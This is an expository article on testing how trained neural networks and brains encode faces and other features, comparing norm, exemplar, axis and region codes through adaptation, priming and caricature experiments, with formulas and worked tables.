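# Testing how trained neural networks encode features: repeated exposure, input changes and the choice of readout

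## Background: what is being tested, and how a fixed network can be exposed repeatedly

A perturbation probe tests how a trained neural network encodes some property of its input. An experimenter either exposes the network to one input and measures its response to another, or changes a single input in small steps, and then infers from the change in response how the network represents the property. Psychologists developed this reasoning to study human vision and relied on it heavily in a long dispute about how people represent faces. Researchers have since applied it to artificial networks that process images or text. The inference is indirect because the response depends not only on the network's internal representation, but also on how the exposure affected that representation and on the method used to turn the resulting activity into an answer.

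### Units, layers and features

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, sums the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on a single number, its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and in a feedforward network activity runs one way, from the input through each layer to the output. AlexNet, for example, is a feedforward network that recognises objects in photographs. It has five convolutional layers, in which each unit responds to a limited patch of the image, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The fifth convolutional layer alone has 43,264 units. Training sets the weights, which are called frozen if they stay unchanged afterwards.

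A feature is a property of the input that the activations may carry. For example, morphing software can turn a photograph of a face into a graded series that runs from young to old, or from the average of many faces to one particular man, Adam. A picture's position in the series is then its value for age or identity. Each picture produces 43,264 numbers in that layer of AlexNet, which may or may not contain information about its position. The tests are meant to identify the code, which is the rule that turns the position into the pattern of numbers.

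### Face space, norms and exemplars

Psychologists often treat faces as points in a *face space*, an idea Valentine proposed in 1991. Each dimension represents a way faces differ, and the distance between two points represents how dissimilar the faces are. Nobody has settled what the dimensions are. They could be measurements such as the distance from eyes to mouth, or broad properties such as age and gender. *Face Adaptation and Face Priming as Tools for Getting Insights* cites one modelling estimate of between 15 and 22 dimensions, and other authors who think the number is much higher. The average face lies at the centre, and because most faces are fairly typical, the points are densest there and sparser further away.

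In face space, a straight line from Adam through the average face at the centre leads to "anti-Adam", a face that differs from the average in exactly the opposite way. If Adam's jaw is wider than average, anti-Adam's is narrower. Leopold and colleagues built their stimuli along such lines, in an experiment that *Visual adaptation and face perception* (Webster and MacLeod, 2011) treats as central evidence about face coding. A network layer also has a space, with one dimension per unit, but its geometry is not guaranteed to resemble that of face space.

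The debate has mostly been about two kinds of code. In a norm code, units signal how far Adam differs from the average face, or norm, and in which direction. In an exemplar code, each unit stands for one stored face and responds according to how similar Adam is to it, without reference to an average. Ross and Palmeri (2016), in *The Importance of Formalizing Computational Models of Face Adaptation Aftereffects*, point out that both codes predict much the same facts about recognition, including the effects of typicality and caricature. Valentine explained why in a remark quoted in *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*: stored faces are sparser farther from the norm. A distinctive face is therefore both far from the average and has few neighbours, so either code can explain why it is easy to recognise. Ordinary recognition data could not distinguish the two codes, but it seemed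 that adaptation might.

### Where the method comes from

The method is older than the argument over faces. After someone has stared at a tilted line, a vertical line appears to tilt the other way; after a tall ellipse, a circle looks wide. On the standard explanation, which Webster and MacLeod set out, the visual system encodes orientation or shape by the relative activity of several channels, each responsive to a limited range, and adaptation biases this balance by weakening the channels that respond to the adapting stimulus. Experimenters could estimate how many channels there are, and how selective each one is, by testing which stimuli cause aftereffects in which others. *fMRI adaptation* applies the same logic to brain imaging. A typical voxel, the small block of tissue from which a scanner takes one reading, contains more than 100,000 neurons, so its average signal can be identical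 for two stimuli that drive quite different cells. Barron, Garvert and Behrens (2016), in *Repetition suppression*, explain how repetition can help distinguish them. In early recordings from single neurons in monkeys, a light that flashed every two seconds evoked a weaker and weaker response over fifteen minutes, and the response recovered fully after fifteen minutes without the light. So if the scanner shows a weaker signal to stimulus X after Z than after Y, X and Z presumably share neurons. This inference is uncertain because a region can also inherit its weaker response from an earlier region that feeds it, and because repetition might change neurons in several ways. Alink, Abdulrahman and Henson (2018), in *Forward models demonstrate that repetition suppression is best modelled by local neural scaling*, compared four candidate mechanisms in three variants each, and only one combination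 fitted all six features of their imaging data.

### From input to reported value

Every test of this type, on people or on machines, relies on the same chain:

input → code → effect of exposure → readout → reported value

In Leopold's experiment, participants first learned to name four faces, Adam, Jim, John and Henry. They were equally likely to give the average face, shown on its own, any of the four names. After looking at anti-Adam, the *adaptor*, for a few seconds, they were more likely to call the average face "Adam". This shift in the reported value is the *aftereffect*. The experimenter knows which picture was on the screen and which name the participant gave, and must infer everything in between. Ross and Palmeri complain that most predictions about face aftereffects dealt only with the representation in face space and largely ignored the last step of this inference, how activity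 in face space produces a name. They built working models with an input layer, a face-space layer and an output layer that learned the four names, and more than one code reproduced the human data.

A little notation makes the difficulty plain. Write *f*(*x*) for the activity that a test input *x* evokes, *f*ₐ(*x*) for the activity that the same input evokes after exposure to an adaptor *a*, and *g* for the readout, whatever it is that turns activity into a reported value. Where that value is a number, such as an age, the aftereffect is

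*g*(*f*ₐ(*x*)) − *g*(*f*(*x*)).

A behavioural experiment measures this difference but leaves *f*, *g* and the change from *f* to *f*ₐ unknown. Exposure might also alter *g*. Webster and MacLeod allow that seeing many faces of one kind may change an observer's criterion without changing sensitivity.

Artificial networks are easier to measure, because anyone with access to the model can record every unit's activation before and after exposure. But the experimenter still has to choose a readout, which is a way to get an age from tens of thousands of activations. Suppose that three units respond most strongly to faces aged 20, 40 and 60, and that a 40-year-old face evokes responses of 2, 10 and 2. Exposure to a 60-year-old face then halves the third response to 1. A readout that takes the preferred age of the most active unit gives 40 both before and after exposure. A readout that averages the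 three preferred ages, weighted by the responses, gives 40 before and about 38.5 after. Only the second readout shows an aftereffect, although the encoding and the exposure are the same in both cases.

Real experiments also require a choice of readout. Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020), in *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation*, looked for AlexNet's boundary between male and female faces. AlexNet was trained to classify objects and has no output for gender, so they needed their own readout to derive a boundary from each layer's activations. Other possible readouts are a network's own output layers, if they report the feature being studied, and a *linear probe*, which is a linear classifier or regression fitted to the frozen network's activations. A reported value always depends on both the network and the readout.

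### Why a frozen network has no aftereffect

An aftereffect requires some trace of the adaptor to remain when the test input arrives, and an ordinary feedforward network keeps none. Vinken and colleagues describe the activations and output of standard AlexNet as "a fixed function of the input image". Even after a thousand presentations of anti-Adam, the average face evokes the same activations in such a network as it would have with no adaptor. The activity at time *t* is *f*(*x*ₜ), which does not depend on earlier inputs. To study adaptation in a trained network, researchers must therefore add something that preserves information about earlier inputs, and they have done so in four ways.

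**Adding a suppression rule.** Vinken and colleagues gave every unit in AlexNet an adaptation state, a second number that builds up while the unit is active, fades when it is not, and reduces the unit's response. The weights stay frozen. They used the same settings for all units, chosen by hand to produce a gradual build-up and recovery. Later work has reused the rule. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* applies it with the same settings in a network that processes a sequence of images. *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* adds noise and a memory term, subtracts the suppression at a different point in the calculation, and sets the constant for its strength to 0.06 instead of Vinken and colleagues' 0.7. Because the rule builds suppression into the network, finding some suppression is not a discovery, but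 the pattern that results after it passes through the fixed, trained weights can be informative.

In a recurrent network, connections carry activity from one moment to the next, and training determines what they carry. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) describes a model of the retina whose filters covered only 400 milliseconds, too short to capture the slower adaptation seen in real retinas. Adding a recurrent layer with a ten-second history did not improve predictions of responses to natural scenes, but the layer learned to adapt over a few seconds when image contrast suddenly changed, without a built-in rule for doing so. However, when Vinken and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a task in which ignoring a repeated noise pattern helps, the networks did not always respond less to repeated input, depending on the number of parameters. A recurrent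 network can solve such a task without reducing its response to repeated input.

**Placing repetitions in a language model's context.** A language model assigns probabilities to words based on their context, the surrounding or preceding text. Psycholinguists study exposure through *priming*, in which one word or sentence structure affects how people respond to a later one. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), this method does not carry over naturally to language models because they have no concept of time. One workaround is to put the priming word in the text before the sentence being tested. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeats a single noun up to 30 times before measuring the probability the model gives that noun. The weights are frozen, so the model is still a fixed function of its input. The exposure and the test are parts of the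 same input, order in the text replaces order in time, and deleting the earlier words removes the exposure.

**Training briefly on new examples.** In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) took fully trained language models, trained them further on 20 sentences that shared a structure, and then tested them on 50 other sentences that had almost no content words in common with the first set. They measured the fall in *surprisal*, the negative log probability that the model gives to a word. If training on one structure lowers the surprisal of another, they infer that the model represents the two similarly, much as fMRI researchers infer shared neurons from a weaker signal. The extra training changes the weights, so the comparison is between two slightly different networks. The size of the effect must therefore also depend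 on how the training procedure distributes its corrections, which has no obvious counterpart in neuronal fatigue.

Suppression and priming are also expected to shift responses in opposite directions. Suppression tends to push a report away from the adaptor, as when adapting to anti-Adam makes an average face look like Adam. Priming is supposed to make the repeated word or structure more expected. A shift that would count as evidence of shared units in face adaptation can therefore have the opposite sign in language models.

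### Changing one input in steps

The other main kind of perturbation probe changes an input a little at a time. It needs no memory, so an unmodified feedforward network will do. One might show AlexNet the average face, then a face a tenth of the way to Adam, then two tenths, and so on, recording the activations at each step. The order of the pictures doesn't matter, because each picture produces the same activations whatever came before it. The result is a curve of response against position on the line, which describes the code (or the code and a readout together) in a single fixed condition. An exposure experiment keeps the test input the same and changes the condition of the network or, in a language model, the text that precedes the test. Many experiments combine the two. Vinken and colleagues ran a series of morphs from an average male to an average female face through their modified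 AlexNet, exposed it to an adaptor, and ran the series again. Each run alone is a stepwise test, and the aftereffect is the distance between the two curves.

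## Norm, exemplar and axis codes in formulas

The curve from a stepwise test is informative only if we know what each code predicts. Deriving those predictions requires a *response function*, a formula that gives the response *r* of one unit to an input *x*. Johnston, in *Exemplar-based and Norm-based Models of Face Recognition*, credits the distinction between norm and exemplar codes to Valentine's 1991 work. This distinction does not determine the formula, because several response functions fit each code.

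The input *x* is a list of coordinates, such as jaw width and eye height. The norm μ and a stored face *e* are lists of the same kind. Vertical bars stand for length, so |*x* − μ| is the distance from the norm to the input. The product *w*·*x* is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If *w* has length 1, *w*·*x* is the *projection* of *x* on *w*, which measures how far *x* lies in the direction of *w*. For a unit in a trained network, the coordinates could also be the activations of the layer below. The choice of coordinates matters because a unit may depend on those activations in a very simple way but on jaw width in a complicated way.

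### Units that refer to a norm

The simplest norm unit projects the departure from the norm onto a preferred direction and sets negative results to zero:

*r* = max(0, *w*·(*x* − μ)).

If *w* points from the average face towards Adam, the unit is silent at the average, responds more strongly as the morph approaches Adam, and responds more strongly still to a caricature of him. It stays silent between the average and anti-Adam, where a partner unit with direction −*w* responds. Webster and MacLeod describe such a pair as a split-range code. Each unit can use its whole response range for half of the faces, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2 over two independently noisy units that both span the full range.

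A second version treats distance and direction separately. Giese and Leopold proposed it in 2005, and Ross (2011), in *Norm- and Exemplar-Based Models of Face Recognition*, implemented it roughly as follows. Let θ be the angle, measured at the norm, between the input and the unit's preferred face. Then

*r* = |*x* − μ| × ((1 + cos θ)/2)ᵏ,

where *k* sets how sharply the unit is tuned to direction. A step from the average towards Adam leaves θ unchanged. Every unit's response therefore grows by the same factor, and the pattern across units keeps its shape. Webster and MacLeod compare direction to hue and distance to saturation. They call a code with many units tuned to different directions a hybrid, because it has a special point for strength (the norm) but no special direction, much as an exemplar code has no special face. With *k* = 1, the formula is half the distance from the norm plus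 half the projection on the preferred direction. A face at right angles to Adam therefore still drives Adam's unit to some extent, whereas it has no effect on the rectified projection.

The third norm code uses two opposed pools. Susilo (2010) illustrates it with eye height: one pool responds more the higher the eyes are, and the other more the lower they are. One can write the two as smooth ramps,

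*r*₊ = 1/(1 + exp(−(*x* − μ)/*s*)) and *r*₋ = 1/(1 + exp((*x* − μ)/*s*)),

where *s* sets how gradual the ramps are. Both pools respond at one half when the eyes are at average height. Neither does anything remarkable at that point, so only the balance between them marks the norm. Jeffery, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *Coding Facial Identity*, add a third channel tuned to the norm itself, in order to explain aftereffects that two opposed channels could not produce.

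### Units that refer to cases, axes or regions

An exemplar unit compares the input with one stored case:

*r* = exp(−|*x* − *e*|²/2σ²).

The response is 1 when the input matches the stored face and falls off equally in every direction, at a rate set by the tuning width σ. The *multichannel code* uses the same function on a single dimension, such as eye height, with a row of units that each prefer a different value. No value is special to such a row, but Webster and MacLeod point out that whether a value is special also depends on the stimulus. A natural image contains both coarse and fine detail, so it drives all the channels for spatial scale together. Blurring or sharpening the image changes the balance between them, and one balance looks properly focused. Narrow channels can therefore have a norm when the stimulus is broad.

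An axis unit computes

*r* = *w*·*x* + *b*,

where the constant *b* is the *bias*. The response changes steadily along *w* and ignores any change at right angles to it. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, found that the firing rates of face cells in macaques were proportional to a projection of this kind. They also engineered faces of drastically different appearance that evoked identical responses in single cells. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* uses the same equation, with coordinates for shape (the positions of the outline, eyes, nose and mouth) and for the texture that remains once shape is removed.

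A cell's axis may change. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that, in macaque face cells, axes fitted to responses to non-face objects did not correlate with axes fitted to responses to faces. The face axis at first lined up with the object axis, then switched about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. An axis fitted to one set of pictures in one time window may therefore poorly describe how the cell responds to other pictures or at other times.

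A region unit responds to any input within one part of feature space. In its sharpest form, *r* is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, propose this code for some neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus. They showed 12 neurosurgical patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. They arranged the photographs on a two-dimensional map, using the activations of a network trained to recognise faces, and looked for regions where a neuron fired more than chance would predict. Of the 102 neurons that responded to several people, 42 responded only to people within a single region. These regions covered between 1.8 and 9.8 per cent of the map. The researchers report that the results also held in the full space of thousands of activations, which suggests that the reduction to two dimensions did not produce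 them.

An exemplar unit with a threshold also responds within a region, a ball around *e*, so what distinguishes it is that its centre is a stored case. Cao and colleagues use "exemplar" differently, for neurons that respond to one person however much the pictures of that person differ.

The table shows how one unit of each kind responds when each is set to favour Adam. The average face is at 0, Adam is at distance 1, and the caricature is at distance 2 in the same direction. The "side face" is also at distance 1 from the average, but at a right angle to Adam. The settings are *k* = 1, *s* = 0.5, σ = 1, a bias of 1 for the axis unit, and a region that extends 0.5 from Adam.

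| Unit | Anti-Adam | Average | Adam | Caricature | Side face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified projection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Distance and angle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| One of two opposed pools | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Exemplar | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Region | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No unit's response decreases at any point from anti-Adam to Adam. The exemplar and region units stand out from the others only beyond Adam, and the first two norm units differ only at the side face. An experiment that morphs the average face into Adam and stops there would miss both differences.

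### How the norm disappears into the bias

Take the projection of *x* − μ without rectification, add a baseline *c*, and multiply out:

*w*·(*x* − μ) + *c* = *w*·*x* + (*c* − *w*·μ).

The right-hand side is an axis unit with bias *c* − *w*·μ. Suppose the average face has a jaw 12 cm wide and eyes 6 cm apart, and Adam's face measures 14 and 7. The unit weights jaw width by 2 and eye spacing by 1, with no baseline. As a norm unit it computes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. As an axis unit with a bias of −30 it computes 2 × 14 + 7 − 30, which is also 5. The two descriptions agree on every other face too, so showing more faces doesn't help to tell them apart. The bias doesn't identify the norm either, because it depends only on the norm's position along *w*. An average face with a jaw 10 cm wide and eyes 10 cm apart would also give −30.

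Rectifying both sides leaves them equal. AlexNet's units set negative sums to zero, so each one has the form of a rectified norm unit with respect to the layer below, and any point where its sum is zero could serve as its "norm". If many units had zero sums at the average face, that would be a real finding about the population's biases, but training might have set those biases for some other reason. Engineers use the same identity with batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that subtracts a stored mean from each unit's input. After training, they often fold this subtraction into the weights and bias of a neighbouring layer, which removes the stored mean without changing the outputs.

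The opposed pools have the same ambiguity. Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, modelled a population of smooth ramps, each with a randomly chosen preferred direction, and included a parameter for how far the ramp's midpoint lies from the norm. When this parameter is zero, the ramp is a two-pool norm code; otherwise it is an axis code with a different bias followed by the same squashing function. A static test that includes side faces can, however, identify the distance-and-angle unit, because no weighted sum of coordinates equals |*x* − μ|.

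For the projection, then, the two codes differ only if exposure moves μ. Suppose that an adaptor *a* draws the norm a fraction β of the way towards itself. The response to every test face then changes by −β*w*·(*a* − μ), and exposure to the average face changes nothing. An axis unit with fixed *w* and *b* has no aftereffect at all. But an axis unit could also undergo ordinary suppression, and lose an amount equal to β times its response to the adaptor. Its response would then be

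*w*·*x* + *b* − β(*w*·*a* + *b*).

If *b* = −*w*·μ, the moving norm gives exactly this result, so a shift of the norm and simple suppression describe the same change. Exposure to the average face can distinguish them if the unit's zero point is elsewhere, because it will then suppress the axis unit without moving the norm.

### How a fixed length turns similarity into projection

The exemplar code has a near-equivalence of its own. In general, |*x* − *e*|² = |*x*|² + |*e*|² − 2*x*·*e*. If *x* and *e* both have length 1, this becomes 2 − 2*x*·*e*, and the exemplar unit's response is

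exp(−|*x* − *e*|²/2σ²) = exp((*x*·*e* − 1)/σ²).

This is an axis unit with *w* = *e*/σ² and *b* = −1/σ², followed by an exponential. Because the exponential function is increasing, the exemplar unit ranks any set of inputs exactly as the axis unit does. The caricature identified the exemplar unit in the table, but when all inputs lie on a sphere, none can be further out than Adam in Adam's direction. On the sphere, an axis unit's response also peaks, at the point furthest along its axis.

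The only remaining difference is the shape of the curve. As the input rotates from *e* to a right angle with *e*, the projection falls from 1 to 0, while the exemplar response falls from 1 to 0.37 if σ is 1, and to 0.02 if σ is 0.5. To use this difference, an experimenter would need to know independently what function the network applies after the projection.

This matters for any layer that normalises its activations. Many language models use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so every resulting vector has a length equal to the square root of the number of units. Many face-recognition networks scale their final vector to length 1. In such layers, evidence that a unit responds to similarity to a stored case is also evidence that it responds along an axis. This requires only the inputs to have a fixed length. The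 stored case can have a different length, because |*e*|² is constant for a single unit and goes into the bias. However, the learned rescaling that usually follows layer normalisation can make the input lengths vary again by stretching some coordinates more than others. AlexNet does not give a whole layer's activity a fixed length, so one can still test how units in its layers respond beyond Adam.

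Dividing by a sum can have a similar effect even when lengths vary. To build his two-pool model, Ross started with exemplar units, gave each stored face *e* a partner at the mirror-image position across the norm, and divided each unit's response by the total for the pair. The |*x*|² terms cancel, which leaves

*r* = 1/(1 + exp(−2(*e* − μ)·(*x* − μ)/σ²)).

This is a smooth ramp along the line from the norm to *e*, so two exemplar units measured against each other make a norm code. By the bias argument, they also make an axis code followed by a squashing function.

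### Narrow tuning in many dimensions

Exemplar units in face space can be broadly tuned, so broad tuning does not show that a unit belongs to a norm code. Diagrams of the multichannel code can suggest otherwise, because they usually show narrow bell curves, each covering perhaps a quarter of the dimension. Ross and Palmeri object that a quarter of one dimension becomes, in two dimensions, a circle that covers much less than a quarter of the space. A box a quarter as wide as the space in every direction fills a sixteenth of a plane and about a millionth of a ten-dimensional space. Tiling 100 dimensions this way would take far more units than the brain has neurons. Exemplar models instead place units only at the locations of faces already seen, and those units must be broad to respond to new ones.

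The tuning width can be estimated from the typical distance between faces. If every coordinate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two randomly chosen faces in *d* dimensions are about √(2*d*) apart, give or take 1, however large *d* is. With 50 dimensions, most pairs are between 8 and 12 apart. (Carlin and Kriegeskorte cite this bunching of distances as their reason for choosing faces from a two-dimensional slice through the norm.) An exemplar unit with σ = 1 would respond to a typical face at exp(−50), effectively zero. With σ = 5 the typical response is 0.14, compared with 1 for the stored face, so the unit still discriminates well.

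On any single coordinate, though, the broader unit looks almost untuned. Moving one standard deviation away from the stored face lowers the response by only 2 per cent. If the stored face has a jaw two standard deviations wider than average, then widening another face's jaw from two standard deviations below average to two above raises the response steadily by about 38 per cent, so this exemplar unit has a gentle ramp when judged by jaw width alone.

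Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, found that ramps were the most common form of tuning to facial features in one of the macaque's face areas. By the calculation above, that does not rule out exemplars. Identical responses to very different faces, such as Chang and Tsao obtained, are better evidence for an axis code, but an exemplar unit also responds equally to all faces on a sphere around *e*. An axis code predicts that surfaces of equal response are flat. The sphere's curvature has little effect on the response unless the experimenter takes steps that are long compared with σ. With σ = 5, a sideways step of two standard deviations lowers an exemplar unit's response by 8 per cent, which would be hard to detect in a noisy cell, though not in a network whose activations one can read exactly.

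### An average that no unit stores

Exemplar units also carry information about the average collectively. If the stored faces are normally distributed around μ with standard deviation τ on each coordinate, the expected sum of their responses is proportional to

exp(−|*x* − μ|²/2(σ² + τ²)).

This is a bell-shaped function centred on μ, although no single unit's formula contains μ. It quantifies Valentine's point about exemplar density. In the 50-dimensional example, each unit typically responds at about 0.37 to the average face and 0.14 to an ordinary one.

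Ross uses the summed response to explain a finding by Valentine and Bruce that had originally seemed to require a norm. Although distinctive faces are easier to recognise, people are quicker to classify a typical face as a face. A typical face resembles many stored faces, so its summed response is higher.

The implicit average follows the density of stored faces, which need not peak at their arithmetic mean. Suppose the stored faces form two equally large clusters, such as young and old faces. If the cluster centres are more than 2√(σ² + τ²) apart, the summed response peaks near each centre and dips at the overall mean. A norm model needs more than one norm to reproduce this, and Ross notes that some authors have proposed multiple norms. A mixed population can therefore distinguish an exemplar code from a single-norm code in a way that one uniform cluster cannot.

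Total activity is a simpler test but can be ambiguous. Rectified units and distance-and-angle units are silent at the average face, so their summed activity is lowest there, whereas exemplar units clustered around the average have their highest sum there. Carlin and Kriegeskorte found that fMRI responses across much of visual cortex increased with distance from the average face. This counts against clustered exemplars, and the ramp model fitted better than the exemplar model in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. But a model made only of simple image filters, with no face space, fitted about as well as the ramp model.

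The increase doesn't prove that units measure distance from a norm either. Each of Carlin and Kriegeskorte's ramps rises in only one direction, but if their midpoints lie beyond the norm, averaging over ramps that point in all directions gives a U-shaped curve that is lowest at the norm. A voxel averages over many neurons in much the same way, so it can appear to signal distance from the average face even when none of its neurons does.

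## Changing the input in steps: caricatures and morphs in trained networks

In 2006 Leopold's group ran the stepwise test on single neurons in macaques. They showed the monkeys synthetic but photorealistic human faces at graded distances from an average face, ending in caricatures, and recorded from face-responsive cells in the anterior inferotemporal cortex, late in the visual pathway. Many of the cells changed their response steadily as a face moved away from the average, often responding more strongly. Leopold's group took this as evidence that the cells compare each face with an internal norm. *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2018) reprints the average response of 37 of these cells to four faces.

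The curve alone doesn't establish that, because averaging over cells that each respond more in only one direction can also give a curve that rises in every direction, as in Carlin and Kriegeskorte's ramp model. A caricature also exaggerates every part of a face at once, so a cell that responds only to the eyes would give the same rising curve as a cell that responds to the whole face's distance from the average. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* tested cells in two anterior face areas by swapping eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between pictures of macaques. The cells responded mainly to local features, with very little selectivity for combinations of them.

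Larger steps help to distinguish a response that rises steadily from one that peaks at a stored face, but only up to a point. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* reports that very extreme caricatures engage regions that respond to objects in people's brains, so responses at the far end of the curve may no longer reflect face processing.

### A network that predicts video

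Lotter and colleagues repeated the caricature test on PredNet, a recurrent network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. In each of its four layers, representation units generate a prediction *p* of the layer's target *t*, which in the lowest layer is the image itself. Two populations of error units then compute

*e*₊ = max(0, *t* − *p*) and *e*₋ = max(0, *p* − *t*),

and pass the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to make these errors small.

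The training set had 16,000 sequences, each showing a rotating computer-generated face. The software represents each face by its scores on a set of principal components, the main directions in which a collection of human faces varies. For the test, Lotter and colleagues generated 200 new faces at several levels of caricature. At level 2, every component has a score of either 2 or −2. If the scores are in standard deviations, a level 1 face is about as far from the average face as an ordinary face is, and a level 2 face is twice as far. The reported response is an average over all units in each layer, then over layers.

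The average response of the error units rose with caricature level even when the weights were random, but it rose more after training. Lotter and colleagues think the untrained network responds this way because caricatures tend to have higher contrast and sharper edges, which can drive convolutional layers even without training. If so, that part of the effect comes from the pictures, not from a learned code for faces. Equalising contrast across caricature levels would be one way to check.

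The extra rise after training depended on how PredNet was trained. It was smaller when the training videos were filmed from a car (the KITTI dataset), so experience with faces matters. It was also smaller when PredNet was trained on the same face pictures as stills and only had to reproduce them. The still and rotating sets had the same average face, so a stored average can't fully explain the rise. The rise was largest after training on rotating faces whose component scores varied only half as much.

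Poor prediction would explain most of this more simply than a norm. PredNet's training loss is a weighted sum of the same error activations, so their average roughly measures how badly the network predicts. Caricatures are unusual faces, which a network would probably predict poorly, especially if its training faces were all close to average. A network that had memorised individual faces could also behave this way. Training on two well-separated clusters of faces would help to distinguish memorisation from a single norm.

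The error units have the form of rectified norm units, with *p* in place of the norm. The subtraction is explicit, so the norm can't be absorbed into a bias as it is in AlexNet. On the first frame, *p* can't depend on which face is about to appear, so a learned average could serve as the prediction. Once the face has begun to turn, *p* is a forecast of how that particular face will look next, and the error units measure how the next frame differs from that forecast rather than from an average face.

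Averaging over units removes most of the information about tuning. Since *e*₊ + *e*₋ = |*t* − *p*|, the average increases whichever way the input departs from the prediction, even though each unit responds to departures in only one direction. Averaging also hides differences between units of the same type. Training on the original rotating faces left the representation units, which generate the predictions, with a smaller caricature response than random weights did, while training on the less varied faces increased it. *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos* instead examined PredNet unit by unit, looking for signals of border ownership, which is the side of an edge that belongs to the object in front. A significant fraction of units carried the signal, and removing them increased prediction error more than removing the same number of other units.

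A network that does not predict its input can also respond more to caricatures. Lotter and colleagues tested VGG16, a feedforward network, averaging over the outputs of its five convolutional blocks. With random weights, its response rose with caricature level. Training it to classify objects made this effect weaker than it was with random weights. Training it to judge whether two pictures taken from different angles showed the same face made the effect stronger, though not as strong as in PredNet's error units.

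### Caricatures in a face-recognition network

Averaging over units measures how strongly a layer responds, but a network that recognises people uses the pattern across units. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional neural networks in the face of caricature*, measured how caricature changes that pattern. They morphed laser scans of 140 heads to five identity strengths, from 25 per cent (close to the average) through 100 per cent (the true face) to 125 per cent (a caricature), and rendered each version from five viewpoints under two kinds of lighting. Their main network had 101 layers and was trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. It turns each picture into a vector of 512 numbers and compares two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

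Accuracy in the table is the probability that two pictures of the same person are more similar than two pictures of different people. The second network was smaller and was trained on about half a million photographs.

| Identity strength | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 0.735 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Second network | 0.673 | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

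In the main network, accuracy improved as identity strength increased because pictures of different people became less similar to each other. The similarity between pictures of the same person hardly changed, though its spread narrowed. The 75 per cent version and the caricature were almost equivalent to the true face for the network, while the two weaker versions were less similar to it.

This looks like a code organised around an average, but a layer of plain axis units would do the same. Let the activity at identity strength *s* be

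*f*(*s*) = *m* + *s* *d*,

where *m* is the activity that all the faces share and *d* is specific to one person. Suppose that *d* is twice as long as *m* and at right angles to it, and that the *d*s of different people are at right angles to each other. The cosine between two different people is then 1/(1 + 4*s*²), which falls from 0.80 at a strength of 25 per cent to 0.20 for the true faces and 0.14 for the caricatures. The cosine between a person's true face and the other versions of it is 0.80 at 25 per cent, 0.95 at 50, 0.99 at 75 and above 0.99 at 125. Both of Hill and colleagues' results come out of this without any unit subtracting a norm. In fact, a linear layer that removed all of *m* would show no effect of identity strength, because every version of a face would point in the same direction.

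The cosine also ignores the length of the pattern, and in a population of distance-and-angle units, a caricature changes only that length. The loss function used to train the main network also rescales its vectors to a fixed length. Testing whether activity grows with distance from the average would require measuring the vectors before any rescaling.

One also cannot read the code from individual units of such a layer. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single unit status in deep convolutional neural network codes for face identification*, recorded all 512 top-layer units of a face-recognition network while it processed 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people. Every unit distinguished between people, and identity explained on average 69 per cent of the variance in a unit's response. Most units also distinguished men from women (71.5 per cent) and one viewpoint from another (54.7 per cent), although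 these properties explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in a typical unit. Two randomly chosen units identified people with an accuracy of 0.72, on the same scale as in the table, and 16 units reached 0.95.

Identity, gender and viewpoint separate much better along directions that combine many units than in single units. When Parde and colleagues ordered the principal components of the activity by how much variance they explain, identity was mostly in the first 150 or so, gender roughly in the next 50, and viewpoint in those after 200. They conclude that meaning lies in directions through the whole space and can't be inferred from single units. An experimenter who wants a response curve for a series of morphs must therefore first choose a readout by deciding which direction to measure along.

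### Regions on a two-dimensional map

In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) propose that a single network uses different codes at different stages. They gave a VGG-16 trained on faces the celebrity photographs from their group's work with neurosurgical patients. In their account, the earlier layers use an axis code, the two layers before the output (FC6 and FC7, with 4,096 units each) add a region code, and the output layer uses an exemplar code.

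Only the region code, of the three, is based on a measurement of tuning. Wang and colleagues call the other two the network's "default". They assign an axis code to units because each one combines features from the previous layer, but that is equally true of units in FC6, FC7 and the output layer. They assign an exemplar code to the output layer because each of its units identifies one person across very different pictures. That describes what an output unit has learned to do, but its response function is still a weighted sum of FC7 activity plus a bias, followed by a step that scales the outputs to add up to 1.

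To find regions, they listed the people that each unit "encodes", meaning those to whom it responds at least two standard deviations above its mean response to everyone. They then checked whether the people on a unit's list were neighbours on a two-dimensional map of the layer's activity. Among units that encoded several people, 24.9 per cent in FC6 and 36.5 per cent in FC7 met this test, so most did not have a region. A typical region covered 5 to 6 per cent of the map.

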